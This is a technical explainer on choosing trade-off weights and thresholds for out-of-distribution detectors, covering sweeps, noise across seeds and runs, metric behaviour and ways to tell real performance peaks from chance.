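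Lee and Kang also list the benchmark's results for the softmax baseline, which has nothing to tune. On the same network, it scores 76.02% on near-OOD data and 85.23% on far-OOD data. Every version of PLF and VRA in the table beats it on far-OOD data. On near-OOD data, both detectors do worse than the baseline after tuning on noise or adversarial images, and VRA also does worse after tuning on left-out classes. A developer who mainly expects near-OOD inputs could therefore get worse results from a more elaborate detector with a badly chosen setting than from the baseline.

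The method rests on the hypothesis that left-out classes are hard outliers and that a detector tuned on hard cases will also handle easy ones. The results support the first claim better than the second. On the two ImageNet benchmarks, tuning on left-out classes beat tuning on real photographs in eight of ten near-OOD comparisons and in none of the ten far-OOD comparisons.

Part of that pattern may come from the real photographs. For ImageNet, the benchmark's tuning images come from OpenImage-O, a far-OOD dataset, and Lee and Kang point out that the benchmark also reports results on it. For the CIFAR datasets, the tuning images come from Tiny ImageNet, a near-OOD dataset. There the pattern disappears, and left-out classes did better in four of ten comparisons in each group. The simplest explanation for both results is that a tuning set helps most with outliers similar to those it contains.

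### What the redrawn samples can check

The choice of M in step 5 has two weaknesses. One is that it uses fresh images from the same left-out classes, and the same networks. New pictures of ships, frogs and trucks can reveal that the setting has adapted to particular images, but not that it has adapted to those classes in general.

A stricter check would measure the setting on classes not used to choose it. *DCV-ROOD Evaluation Framework* (2025) keeps each OOD class whole when dividing outlier data for evaluation, so that no class appears in both training and test data. Mondal and colleagues' method could do the same by tuning on some splits and choosing M on others with different left-out classes.

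The other weakness is that each value of M comes with its own networks and outliers. A high AUROC in step 5 may mean that the setting is good, or just that this M makes the test easier. The problem is worse for σ and ε, because stronger alterations are often easier to detect. Choosing the strength with the highest AUROC can therefore favour the substitutes that are least like difficult outliers.

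The results on the 200-class version of ImageNet show that the rule can go wrong. Mondal and colleagues tried leaving out 10, 20, 30 and 40 classes. For ASH, KNN and PLF, the setting the method chose had the lowest average AUROC on the real outliers, or tied for the lowest. The best setting would have scored about 0.9 points higher in each case. But for VRA, the method chose the best of the four settings.

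Mondal and colleagues call their approach robust to the number of left-out classes, M. AUROC does change little with M for most detectors, but it varies more for PLF. On ImageNet with ResNet-50, leaving out 50 classes gave PLF its highest average AUROC of the six values tried, 87.27%, while the lowest was 85.09%. With MobileNet-V2, leaving out 50 classes gave the lowest average, 78.77%, and leaving out 100 gave the highest, 81.12%. A value of M that works for one network may therefore be a poor default for another.

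### A trial on a trade-off weight

The settings in these experiments are mostly thresholds, percentages and neighbour counts, but Lee and Kang tried the left-out-class method on a trade-off weight, α, which sets how much the variance of the class distances counts relative to the nearest distance. On CIFAR-100, the resulting detector had a lower AUROC than VarRatio, their score without a constant, and the chosen α differed by a factor of ten between class splits. They mention the trial only briefly and give no figures for the difference in AUROC.

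The method's lower score than VarRatio is weak evidence against it, because choosing α on real outliers didn't beat VarRatio either. When Lee and Kang chose α on Tiny ImageNet photographs, the detector had an average AUROC of 80.74%, compared with 80.84% for VarRatio. The variation in α is more worrying, because if α differs by a factor of ten between single splits, the average over splits may depend heavily on which classes were drawn. How much this harms detection depends on how quickly AUROC changes with α in that range, which Lee and Kang don't report.

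Some of the tenfold difference may come from the networks rather than the outliers, because every split requires a new network and the best α depends on the scale of that network's distances. Mondal and colleagues avoid part of this problem for VRA and PLF by expressing the cut-offs as percentiles of the ID activations, which adjust to each network. The unit-free form of α would do the same for the weighted sum, but Lee and Kang do not say whether they used it in this trial. Repeating the trial with unit-free weights would show how much of the difference comes from scale and how much from the choice of left-out classes.

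## Why a sweep over the weight can show a sharp peak

A badly chosen weight does more harm when detection performance changes quickly around the best value. A sensitivity sweep measures this by varying one weight while keeping everything else fixed. Some published sweeps look almost flat, while others have a narrow peak or a sudden drop. A curve can look sharp because of the outliers, but also because of the plotting axis, the overlap between the two terms, failed training runs or the performance measure.

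### How to run a sweep

A sweep needs outliers, real or substitute, because it measures detection at each value of the weight. Trying many values of a post-hoc weight α takes little compute, but each value of a training weight λ requires training a new network on the same data with the same schedule. Published sweeps over λ therefore often have only four or five points, and a narrow peak can easily fall between them.

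The weights in the sweep should grow by a roughly constant factor, as in 0.01, 0.02, 0.05 and 0.1, because their effect depends on the size of one term relative to the other. The sweep should include zero as a reference and, for a combined score, the second score alone. If the best value lies at the end of the range, the range is too short. Drawing a separate curve for each outlier dataset also helps, since an average can hide curves that move in opposite directions.

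In a post-hoc sweep, the difference between the combined scores of an ID input and an outlier is linear in α, the weight on the second score, so the pair changes order at most once as α rises from zero. Pairs that both scores rank correctly stay correctly ranked. AUROC rises as long as increasing α corrects the order of more pairs than it makes incorrect.

Suppose the first score ranks 90 of 100 pairs correctly. If adding the second score corrects the order of four pairs at weights α below 0.05 and reverses six correct ones between 0.05 and 0.1, AUROC rises from 90% to 94%, then falls to 88%. A sharp peak means many pairs change order within a narrow range of α.

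### The axis and the grid

Kim and Yoon swept the weight on the variance term in MahaVar for three ImageNet networks, using the OpenImage-O tuning images. These are some of their 19 values, with AUROC in per cent:

| α | ResNet-50 | Swin-B | ViT-B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 92.25 | 93.35 | 92.28 |
| 0.001 | 92.28 | 93.37 | 92.29 |
| 0.01 | 92.45 | 93.49 | 92.35 |
| 0.02 | 92.60 | 93.61 | 92.41 |
| 0.05 | 92.75 | 93.90 | 92.52 |
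| 0.07 | 92.64 | 94.02 | 92.55 |
| 0.1 | 92.20 | 94.10 | 92.50 |
| 0.15 | 90.95 | 93.97 | 92.24 |
| 0.2 | 89.30 | 93.54 | 91.73 |

The ResNet-50 curve is a hump on a linear axis from 0 to 0.2, rising over the first quarter and falling over the rest. On a logarithmic axis from 0.0001 to 0.2, it is nearly flat for most of the way, rises slightly, and then drops steeply in the last fifth. A logarithmic axis can't include zero, so the result at α = 0 has to be shown as a separate line. Kim and Yoon's full search went up to α = 10. On a linear axis that long, the whole table would fall within the first 2%, and the hump would look like a spike.

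The peak also looks sharper when the vertical axis covers a narrower range. The fall from 92.75% to 89.30% fills most of the plot's height if the axis runs from 89% to 93%, but only 7% of it if the axis runs from 50% to 100%.

A poorly chosen grid can miss the peak. A developer who tried only 0, 0.1 and 0.2 would conclude that the variance term is useless for ResNet-50. With only powers of ten, they would choose 0.01 and gain 0.20 of the available 0.50 points. Kim and Yoon's grid contains many tiny values at which MahaVar hardly changes, but they also used it for a second detector, NCI, whose weight multiplies the summed size of all the features. NCI's best weights on ImageNet were between 0.0001 and 0.0005.

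CORE, which adds two z-scored scores, seems much less sensitive to the weight. Yang and colleagues gave the confidence score a weight of α and the other score a weight of 1 − α. Averaged over five combinations of network and dataset, AUROC stayed between 84.1% and 84.9% for α from 0.3 to 0.7. It was about 2.4 points below its best value when α was 0.1 or 0.9.

The CORE and MahaVar sweeps use different scales. Moving CORE's α from 0.3 to 0.7 changes the ratio of its two weights by a factor of 5.4. In MahaVar's sweep on ResNet-50, AUROC stays within 0.55 points of its maximum as the weight increases fivefold, from 0.02 to 0.1. When both sweeps are compared by ratio, MahaVar's peak is no sharper than CORE's.

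The important difference is how much each detector gains from combining its terms. CORE's average AUROC is 3.6 points higher than that of its better component, so a loss of 0.8 points still leaves most of the gain. On ResNet-50, the variance term adds only half a point, and doubling the best α from 0.05 to 0.1 makes the detector slightly worse than it is without the term. This optimum is fragile even though the curve is fairly flat. The range Kim and Yoon recommend searching, 0.05 to 0.1, includes that worse value.

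Averaging over networks would have hidden this. The mean AUROC of the three networks stays between 92.9% and 93.1% for every α they tried from 0.03 to 0.1, because Swin-B keeps improving while ResNet-50 gets worse. CORE's published range is also an average, although Yang and colleagues found a wide plateau around 0.5 in each of the five cases.

### Two scores that measure nearly the same thing

A peak can also be narrow because the two scores overlap. Take again two normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 1 and gaps of δ₁ and δ₂ between the average outlier and the average ID input, but now with a correlation of ρ within each group. The gap between the groups on the combined score, in standard deviations, is then

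d′(α) = (δ₁ + αδ₂) / √(1 + α² + 2αρ)

and AUROC is Φ(d′/√2), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The √2 appears because AUROC compares two random inputs, each with its own variation.

In this example, δ₁ = 1.5 and δ₂ = 1.0. The last column of the table describes a different set of outliers, for which δ₂ = 1.5.

| α | AUROC, ρ = 0 (%) | AUROC, ρ = 0.95 (%) | AUROC, ρ = 0.95, other outliers (%) |
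|---|---|---|---|
| −1.2 | 55 | 70 | 30 |
| −1.0 | 60 | 87 | 50 |
| −0.77 | 66 | 92 | 75 |
| −0.4 | 76 | 89 | 84 |
| 0 | 86 | 86 | 86 |
| 0.67 | 90 | 82 | 86 |
| 1.0 | 89 | 81 | 86 |
| 2.0 | 87 | 80 | 86 |

Without correlation, the best α is δ₂/δ₁ = 0.67 and the peak is broad. Any α from about 0.3 to 1.2, a fourfold range, gives an AUROC within a point of the best. With a correlation of 0.95, the best α is −0.77, and only values from about −0.62 to −0.88, a factor of 1.4, come within a point of the best.

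The best weight is negative because the second score is most useful here as a measure of the noise in the first. Subtracting 0.77 times the second score shrinks the gap between the groups from 1.5 to 0.73, but shrinks the standard deviation even more, from 1 to 0.36. At α = −1.2, the gap is down to 0.3 while the standard deviation is 0.4, so most of the advantage has gone. In general, the best weight is

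α = (δ₂ − ρδ₁) / (δ₁ − ρδ₂)

which is negative here because δ₂ is less than ρδ₁. A developer who tries only positive weights would see AUROC fall from the start and would drop the second score.

The weight at the narrow peak also transfers poorly to other outliers. On the second set, α = −0.77 subtracts most of the signal along with the noise. AUROC is 75%, compared with 86% for the first score alone, even though the second score separates these outliers better than those in the first set. If the scores were uncorrelated, the weight of 0.67 chosen on the first set would give 93% on the second.

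Negative weights do occur in practice. Kim and Yoon tried adding a term to MahaVar for the skewness of the class distances, which measures how lopsided their distribution is. The best weight for this term was 10 for ResNet-50 but −10 for Swin-B and ViT-B. The term raised average AUROC only from 88.64% to 88.72%, and Kim and Yoon left it out of their main method partly because the sign of the best weight depended on the network.

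A correlation of 0.95 is much higher than those Yang and colleagues measured. For CORE's two scores, the correlation on ID data ranged from 0.06 to 0.49. They also report 0.75 on a ResNet-18 for the two components of NNGuide, which multiplies the energy score by a measure of similarity to nearby training examples. In the example above, a correlation of 0.75 would make the best α about −0.17, and using it would raise the first score's AUROC by just 0.2 points, so there would hardly be a peak. This cause therefore probably matters only for near-duplicates, such as two scores that both depend mainly on the largest logit.

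Even the 0.75 may overstate the overlap. The formula requires the correlation within each group, but this figure appears to combine ID images and outliers. When a score is good at detection, pooling the two groups creates correlation by itself. Yang and colleagues report a correlation of 0.30 for CORE on the same network with house numbers as outliers, but only 0.08 on the ID images alone.

The benefit of combining two scores depends on how strong and how evenly matched they are, as well as on their correlation. Yang and colleagues suggest that correlation reduces the benefit, and point to CORE's weaker ranking on the WideResNet, where the correlation was 0.49. But that network had the largest gain over the better component, 3.6 points, compared with 1.8 for the ResNet-18, where the correlation was 0.08.

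A developer can measure the correlation on ID data before seeing any outliers. A very high correlation is a sign that the best weight may need to be set precisely and may be hard to transfer, but the developer can't use it to find that weight.

### Training runs that fail

The curve for a training weight can end abruptly because the network no longer trains properly. *Towards In-distribution Compatibility in Out-of-distribution Detection* (Wu, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) compared Outlier Exposure, Energy and its own method, ICE, all of which train on outlier images. Energy trains the network to give ID images high energy scores and outliers low ones. ICE pulls the features of ID images towards the centre of their class and pushes outliers away from the nearest centre.

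The sweep multiplied each method's default weight λ by factors of up to nine. The defaults were 0.5 for Outlier Exposure, 0.1 for Energy and 1.0 for ICE, with CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data.

| Multiple of default λ | FPR95, Outlier Exposure (%) | FPR95, Energy (%) | FPR95, ICE (%) | ID accuracy, Outlier Exposure (%) | ID accuracy, ICE (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.03 | 4.12 | 3.33 | 94.88 | 96.38 |
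| 3 | 4.25 | failed | 3.59 | 94.92 | 96.27 |
| 5 | 4.98 | failed | 3.82 | 94.51 | 96.11 |
| 7 | 5.12 | failed | 3.90 | 94.33 | 95.82 |
| 9 | 6.04 | failed | 4.07 | 94.10 | 95.13 |

Outlier Exposure and ICE got worse gradually. Energy failed at three times its default, when the loss became "not a number", the value a computer returns for an undefined calculation. Wu and colleagues write that training fails *above* three times the best value, but in their results the failure begins at or below that point.

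The formula they give for the Energy loss suggests a reason. Its extra term is

λ · (average energy of outliers − average energy of ID images)

Suppose training raises every logit by 5 for ID images and lowers every logit by 5 for outliers. The class probabilities and the classification loss stay the same, but the extra term falls by 10λ. Training can repeat this without end, so the loss as written has no minimum. The extra terms in Outlier Exposure and ICE each have a lowest possible value. Energy uses thresholds to keep the scores within a range, but the thresholds are further settings to tune.

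Such a drop is weak evidence about which outliers the detector would catch. Raising λ also enlarges the training steps on the extra term, so the λ at which the drop occurs may depend on the learning rate. Wu and colleagues ran this sweep on networks trained from scratch, with an initial learning rate of 0.1. In their other experiments, they fine-tuned existing networks at 0.01, and Energy might tolerate a larger λ there.

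The sweep also can't locate a peak, because it includes no weights below the defaults. All three methods had their lowest FPR95 at the smallest weight tested, so a smaller one might have been better.

A large weight can also make a useless solution attractive without causing an error. LoCoOp, the method that adapts CLIP using patches of ID images as outliers, is a good example. Miyai, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *LoCoOp*, keep CLIP itself fixed and learn only 16 vectors that stand in for words in the text prompt. Their loss is

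L = L(classification) − λ · (entropy of the class probabilities on irrelevant patches)

Entropy measures how evenly the probabilities are spread. For the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, it reaches its maximum of log 1,000, or about 6.9, when every class has the same probability.

A model that gives every class equal probability on every input has a classification loss of 6.9. If the entropy is an average over patches, its total loss is 6.9 · (1 − λ). A model that classifies every image correctly with full confidence, but is just as confident about the irrelevant patches, has a total loss of 0. At Miyai and colleagues' setting of λ = 0.25, the uniform model has a total loss of 5.2, so minimizing the loss strongly discourages uniform predictions. The two models have equal losses at λ = 1, and the uniform model has the lower loss above 1.

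The ideal model would classify the images confidently, be unsure about the patches, and have a lower loss than both. But the same few prompt vectors have to do both jobs, so such a model may not be achievable. The arithmetic suggests that LoCoOp becomes risky as λ approaches 1, only four times the value in use.

LoCoOp's other setting, K, determines which patches count as irrelevant, namely those whose K most likely classes do not include the image's correct class. At K = 1,000, no patch counts as irrelevant, so the outlier term disappears. At K = 0, every patch does, including those that show the object the model is supposed to recognise. Miyai and colleagues used K = 200 and found that performance was not very sensitive to K except at extremes such as these. If a sweep tests only a few values, the failure at either extreme could make the results look like a sharp peak.

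### The same networks with different detectors

The best training weight can also depend on which detector the developer applies afterwards. *Beyond the Class Subspace* (Yang, Kar and colleagues, 2026) studies classifiers whose training images all come from one visual domain, such as satellite photographs. Such a classifier learns to tell forests from rivers, but its training does not require it to keep the features that distinguish satellite photographs from other pictures. Without those features, even far-OOD images can be hard to detect.

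The training method adds a second task, in which a small extra output learns to predict the features that DINOv2, a general-purpose image network, computes for the same image. The method removes class-separating directions from these target features so that the prediction concentrates on other visual properties. The loss for this task is one minus the cosine between the prediction and its target, multiplied by the weight λ. The method doesn't need outliers, and the developer discards the extra output after training.

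They trained with four values of λ on seven of the ten land-use classes in EuroSAT, a collection of satellite images, and then ran eight post-hoc detectors. The table gives far-OOD FPR95 for six of the detectors. FPR95 here is the share of ID images flagged when the threshold catches 95% of outliers. Each figure is a mean over five class splits.

| Detector | λ = 0.5 (%) | λ = 1.0 (%) | λ = 1.5 (%) | λ = 2.0 (%) |
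|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCALE | 21.16 | 10.19 | 22.87 | 24.47 |
| Energy score | 21.30 | 10.31 | 23.08 | 19.83 |
| Softmax baseline | 20.65 | 11.42 | 23.84 | 14.45 |
| ReAct | 36.08 | 28.67 | 14.84 | 14.58 |
| ViM | 3.22 | 2.27 | 2.23 | 2.69 |
| Mahalanobis | 2.78 | 1.80 | 1.84 | 4.81 |

For SCALE, λ = 1.0 looks like a sharp optimum because FPR95 more than doubles at λ = 1.5. Over the same step, ReAct's FPR95 falls by almost half, and ViM's hardly changes.

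At λ = 1.5, SCALE, the energy score and the softmax baseline each get worse by 12 to 13 points. All three rely on the logits, so the cause is probably in the trained networks rather than in SCALE itself. ReAct, which clips large activations before computing an energy score, improves. This suggests that a few unusually large activations could be hurting the other three, although the experiment doesn't test this.

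With the three left-out EuroSAT classes as near-OOD outliers, SCALE's FPR95 was 40.98% at λ = 1.0 and reached its lowest value, 35.35%, at λ = 1.5. Seven of the eight detectors did best on these classes at λ = 1.5, and the Mahalanobis detector did best at 0.5. A developer using SCALE would therefore choose 1.0 for far-OOD images and 1.5 for near-OOD ones.

Yang, Kar and colleagues don't report how much the results varied between splits, so part of the jump could be random variation. If four splits had an FPR95 of 10% and one had 75%, the mean would be 23%, almost exactly SCALE's result at λ = 1.5. The softmax baseline's result falls from 21% to 11%, rises to 24% and falls again to 14%, which is also hard to explain as a smooth effect of the weight.

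### Why FPR95 can jump when AUROC hardly moves

FPR95 makes many sweeps look sharper than AUROC does. Suppose four of 100 outliers score below every ID input and the other 96 score above every ID input. AUROC is 96%. A threshold can catch the 96 without flagging any ID inputs, so FPR95 is 0%. If a small change in the weight moves two more outliers to the bottom, AUROC falls to 94%. Only 94 outliers now score above the ID inputs, so a threshold that catches 95 must also flag every ID input, and FPR95 rises to 100%.

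This example is extreme, but FPR95 tends to move more even when the scores are perfectly regular. In the normal model from above,

FPR95 = Φ(1.645 − d′)

where 1.645 is the number of standard deviations below which 95% of a normal distribution lies. When AUROC is about 90%, raising d′ by 0.1 increases AUROC by 1.3 points and reduces FPR95 by 3.9. When AUROC is close to 98%, the same change is worth 0.4 points of AUROC and 2.1 points of FPR95. In the example with a correlation of 0.95, moving α from −0.77 to −1.2 lowers AUROC from 92% to 70% and raises FPR95 from 35% to 81%.

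The formula can show whether a jump in FPR95 is larger than the change in AUROC would predict. On EuroSAT, SCALE's AUROC fell from 97.59% at λ = 1.0 to 94.04% at λ = 1.5. For normally distributed scores with those AUROCs, FPR95 would rise from about 13% to 29%. The observed rise, from 10.19% to 22.87%, is no larger than that, so a general decline in detection is enough to explain it, without any special change in the tail.

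In the next step, from λ = 1.5 to 2.0, SCALE's AUROC improved to 95.28%, but its FPR95 rose slightly, to 24.47%. If the scores were normally distributed, that AUROC would have lowered FPR95 to about 24%. Yang, Kar and colleagues also report the share of ID images flagged when the threshold catches 98% of outliers, and this fell from 38.82% to 35.82%. So for SCALE, λ = 2.0 is better than 1.5 if the developer wants to catch 98% of outliers, but slightly worse if the target is 95%.

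## Telling a real peak from chance

A sweep can also show a peak by chance. The causes described so far change how well the detector works at different weights, but every point on the curve also contains random error, and the highest point is often one where that error raised the score. To judge whether a peak is real, a developer needs to know how large these errors are and whether the peak reappears when they repeat the measurement.

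### Why the best result looks better than it is

Suppose ten values of λ each have a true AUROC of 90%, and the measurements have independent, normally distributed errors with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The highest of ten such errors is on average 1.54 standard deviations above zero, so the highest measured AUROC will average about 90.8% and the lowest about 89.2%. If the developer chose the highest-scoring value and measured it again, the new result would average 90%.

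| Equally good settings | Expected excess of the best (standard deviations) | Excess if the standard deviation is 0.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.3 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.6 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.8 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.9 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 1.1 |

The excess grows slowly with the number of settings but in direct proportion to the noise. Noise can also make a worse setting score highest. If one of two settings is truly better by 0.5 points and each measurement has a standard deviation of 0.5, the worse one scores higher 24% of the time.

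It is reasonable to assume independent errors for a training weight λ, because each value needs its own network. In a sweep over a post-hoc weight α, all values use the same network and images, so their errors are correlated. If that network is unusually good at spotting these outliers, the whole curve moves up and the order of the settings hardly changes. When any two errors have correlation ρ, the expected excess shrinks by a factor of √(1 − ρ). For ten settings, it falls from 0.77 points to 0.38 at ρ = 0.75 and to 0.17 at ρ = 0.95.

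Sometimes only neighbouring settings share their errors, since α = 0.05 and α = 0.06 rank nearly all pairs of inputs the same way. If 20 settings form five clusters with almost identical errors inside each, the excess is close to that of five settings, 0.6 points instead of 0.9. The shared error remains, and it can make every result in the sweep too high or too low. A developer with a single network can't tell which.

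Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, show that a long search can lead to a worse setting as well as an overestimate of its performance. They drew 1,000 datasets of 64 points from a known source and tuned a classifier's settings on each by cross-validation, which repeatedly trains on part of the data and tests on the rest. The cross-validation error kept falling, but the true error fell for the first 30 to 40 steps and then slowly rose, because the search had begun to fit peculiarities of the samples.

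The risk of mistaking a chance peak for a real one grows with the number of settings being tuned. On the heart dataset, a classifier with a separate scale for each of 13 input features did better on the tuning criterion than one with a single common scale (37.0 against 42.6, where lower is better), but its test error was higher (22.8% against 16.7%). With all 13 scales set equal, the first classifier is equivalent to the second, so its higher error must come from the tuning.

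Tuning one weight leaves much less room for overtuning than tuning 13 scales. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) reports that the harm is typically mild, but that in about 10% of cases the chosen setting generalised worse than the default or the first one tried.

### How much results vary between training runs

For OOD detectors, the standard deviation can be far larger than 0.5 points. Szyc, Walkowiak and Maciejewski (2023), in *Why Out-of-Distribution Detection Experiments Are Not Reliable*, trained a ResNet on CIFAR-10 ten times, changing only the random seed, which sets the network's initial weights among other things. ID accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.27 points. They then ran seven detectors on each network. These are the AUROC results for five of them:

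| Detector | House numbers: standard deviation | House numbers: highest minus lowest | House numbers: rank among seven | CIFAR-100: standard deviation | CIFAR-100: highest minus lowest | CIFAR-100: rank among seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KNN | 14.89 | 50.02 | 1 to 7 | 7.68 | 24.13 | 4 to 7 |
| Mahalanobis | 6.29 | 23.01 | 4 to 7 | 6.84 | 21.53 | 4 to 6 |
| Energy score | 1.52 | 4.77 | 2 to 6 | 0.42 | 1.29 | always 1 |
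| Largest logit | 1.51 | 4.76 | 1 to 5 | 0.42 | 1.28 | always 2 |
| Softmax baseline | 1.09 | 3.28 | 1 to 3 | 0.42 | 1.34 | always 3 |

With house numbers as outliers, the random seed alone could make KNN the best or the worst of the seven methods. Even the softmax baseline had a standard deviation of 1.09 points between training runs. If ten equally good values of λ were each tested with one training run that noisy, the best would look about 1.7 points better than it really was.

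The first three places in the ranking never changed when the outliers came from CIFAR-100, so Szyc and colleagues overstate that case when they write that a researcher could obtain almost any ranking by choosing the seed.

The training and test images were also pooled and split again at random ten times. Across these splits, the accuracy of a MobileNet trained on CIFAR-100 had a standard deviation of 0.50 points. With images of house numbers as outliers, every detector's AUROC varied by more than ten points, and four detectors each came first in at least one split.

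The choice of outlier images mattered much less. Across 100 random draws of 10,000 images from the same outlier dataset, AUROC never varied by more than 1.5 points. A confidence interval that accounts only for the sample of test images would therefore miss most of the noise.

Szyc and colleagues suggest that feature-based detectors are less stable because they must model a space of about 2,000 dimensions from 5,000 images per class. Their own text experiment fits this poorly. They trained BERT, a language model, to sort news articles into three topics and used a fourth topic as outliers. Over eight seeds, the softmax baseline had a standard deviation of 11.79 points, more than twice the 5.21 of KNN, a feature-based detector.

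KNN's instability on images may also be partly due to the networks. KNN averaged 64.27% on CIFAR-100 outliers, whereas Szyc and colleagues quote a benchmark result of 90.5% on near-OOD data. In *Average of Pruning*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2023) trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 five times and averaged over six outlier datasets. The standard deviation of AUROC was only 0.27 points for KNN, compared with 1.02 for the energy score. A developer therefore has to measure the noise on their own network and detector.

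The choice of when to stop training adds more noise. Cheng and colleagues tracked the ResNet-18 through 200 passes over the data, with photographs of scenes as outliers. In the last stage, test accuracy was stable but AUROC swung sharply, so a network saved slightly earlier or later could be a much better or worse detector. Small random changes to the final network's weights had a similar effect. Szyc and colleagues also saw AUROC fluctuate late in training with house numbers as outliers, but it was stable when CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 were each other's outliers.

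Cheng and colleagues recommend averaging the network's weights over all training passes from the hundredth on, which made the AUROC curve steadier with almost no extra computation. A developer sweeping over λ could do this for every value.

Far-OOD results generally seem noisier than near-OOD results. Krumpl and colleagues found that performance across their 56 networks often varied most on artificial images and other outliers that are supposed to be easy to detect. Those networks differed in training method, not just seed, but the pattern matches the larger spread for house numbers in the table.

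### How often the wrong detector wins

In *Addressing Randomness in Evaluation Protocols for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Kirchheim, Gonschorek and Ortmeier (2022) set out to estimate how often a typical experiment picks its winner by luck. They examined a common design in which researchers leave out some classes as outliers, train on the rest, and average the results of five such runs. They carried out 1,000 runs for each of five detectors on each of four image datasets. Then they drew five runs per detector from this pool and noted which detector had the highest average, repeating this 10,000 times in all.

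Temperature scaling, OpenMax and ODIN each had a substantial chance of winning on every dataset. On Tiny ImageNet, all five detectors, including the softmax baseline, won more than 15% of the time on a measure related to AUROC.

Kirchheim and colleagues also counted how many runs it took for Welch's t-test, a standard significance test, to find a significant difference in AUROC between two detectors. Five or fewer runs were enough for only six pairs, and even 1,000 were not enough for several others. Welch's test treats the two sets of runs as independent, so a comparison on the same networks might take far fewer. But repeating a test until it finds a significant difference produces some false positives, so a few of the six results may be due to chance.

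### Noise from the reference data

Results can vary even if the network stays fixed, because many post-hoc detectors estimate class means or distances from a finite set of ID images. Lee and Kang (2026), in *Verdict Instability of OOD Scores under Reference Resampling*, a separate paper from the one on VarRatio, measured this by redrawing the reference images with replacement 200 times and recording the standard deviation T of each input's score. If the scores are roughly normal, the chance that an input's verdict changes is

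Φ(−|score − threshold| / T)

This is 16% for an input whose score lies one T from the threshold, and 2.3% for one at a distance of two T.

Their detector uses the distance to the nearest class mean and adds a penalty, multiplied by a fixed weight λ, for inputs close to the overall mean. They derive the approximation

T² = σ²/n + λ² · (variance of the penalty)

where n is the number of reference images in the nearest class and σ is the spread of that class in the direction of the input. Four times as many images halve the first term's contribution to T. In a set of skin-lesion images whose classes have between 80 and 4,693 examples, scores relative to the smallest class would be nearly eight times as noisy as those relative to the largest, if both had the same spread.

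A trade-off weight also multiplies noise, as the second part of the formula shows. Suppose the distance has a standard deviation of 0.10 and the penalty has one of 0.02. T is then 0.14 at λ = 5 and 0.22 at λ = 10. The penalty was inactive for most inputs in these experiments, but a second score that is always active would add noise for every input.

Across six settings, the nearest class changed in 4.5% to 9.9% of the redraws. The verdict can stay the same when the nearest class changes, so these figures are not error rates. Lee and Kang stress that a stable verdict can be wrong.

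### Testing whether a peak is real

The best value of a trade-off weight is a *fragile optimum* if its advantage disappears when the weight changes slightly, or when the random seed or OOD dataset changes. Each of these changes can be used to test for fragility.

Repeating the sweep with n seeds and averaging divides the standard deviation by √n. With five seeds, 0.5 points become 0.22, and the expected excess of the best of ten settings falls from 0.77 to 0.34. For a true difference d between two settings to equal two standard errors, each setting needs about

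n = 8σ²/d²

independent runs, where σ is the standard deviation of one run. For a difference of 0.5 points, that is eight runs if σ is 0.5 but 72 if σ is 1.5. To remove the excess altogether, the developer can choose the weight using one group of seeds, then compare it with the default on new networks that played no part in the choice.

The pattern across settings is also evidence. If five settings are equally good, the best and worst will still differ by about 2.3 standard deviations on average. In the Outlier Exposure sweep by Bitterwolf and colleagues, that would be 1.4 points, but the share of CIFAR-100 images accepted rose by 7.6 points. The share also rose at every step, and five equally good settings would produce a rise at every step, or a fall at every step, only once in 60 sweeps.

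A finer grid around the peak is most useful for a training weight. If λ = 0.5 looks best and new networks trained at 0.4 and 0.6 do much worse, the peak was probably due to chance. For a post-hoc weight, a smooth hump is weak evidence of a real peak, because neighbouring values share their errors and will give similar results even if the hump is peculiar to one network. The extra points should serve only as a check, because picking the best of 20 values instead of the best of five raises the expected excess from 1.16 to 1.87 standard deviations.

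For a post-hoc weight, the most efficient test is to compare two values on the same networks and look at the differences. Here is a made-up example with AUROC in per cent:

| Seed | α = 0.02 | α = 0.05 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.1 | 88.6 | +0.5 |
| 2 | 90.4 | 90.7 | +0.3 |
| 3 | 86.9 | 87.5 | +0.6 |
| 4 | 89.6 | 89.7 | +0.1 |
| 5 | 87.5 | 88.0 | +0.5 |
| Mean | 88.5 | 88.9 | +0.4 |

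The larger α is better by 0.4 points on average. Comparing the two α values on the same network cancels out that network's own quality, so the standard error of the mean difference is only 0.09, and the improvement is more than four standard errors. If the results were treated as two unrelated groups, the standard error would be 0.87, and the same difference could easily be chance.

In Szyc and colleagues' results on CIFAR-100 outliers, the energy score averaged 87.77% and the largest logit 87.74%. The gap was only 0.03 points, and each score varied by more than a point, yet the energy score was higher with all ten seeds. If two detectors were equally good, one of them would win with all ten seeds only once in 512 experiments, so the difference is real, though far too small to matter. Pairing by seed is less effective for a training weight, because two networks trained with different values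 of λ can end up quite different even if they start from the same seed.

A peak can pass all these tests and still exist for only one kind of outlier, so the developer should also draw the curve for other OOD datasets. Averaging over datasets also reduces noise. In *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, a 2026 paper on detecting unreliable answers from language models, the standard deviation over five seeds fell from 0.10 to 0.05 when the results covered three datasets instead of one.

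Klüttermann and colleagues (2026), in *Why Ranking Anomaly Detection Algorithms Isn't as Reliable as You May Think*, studied classical anomaly detection, which relies much less on neural networks. They found that the seed had a negligible effect on rankings, but that hyperparameter choice and the number of datasets had substantial effects.

In some benchmarks, the seed also determines which classes serve as outliers. *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025) gives this as the reason its results on left-out classes vary noticeably. Such variation reflects both chance in training and real differences between outliers. Kirchheim and colleagues separated the two on handwritten digits by running 100 seeds for each of five fixed class splits, and found that results varied considerably both within and between splits.

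### Choosing from the middle of a plateau

If several neighbouring weights perform almost equally well, a developer can choose one in the middle instead of the one with the highest score. They first set a tolerance, such as 0.2 points of AUROC, and find the range of weights whose scores fall within that tolerance of the best. Then they take the middle of the range on a logarithmic scale, which is the square root of the product of its two ends.

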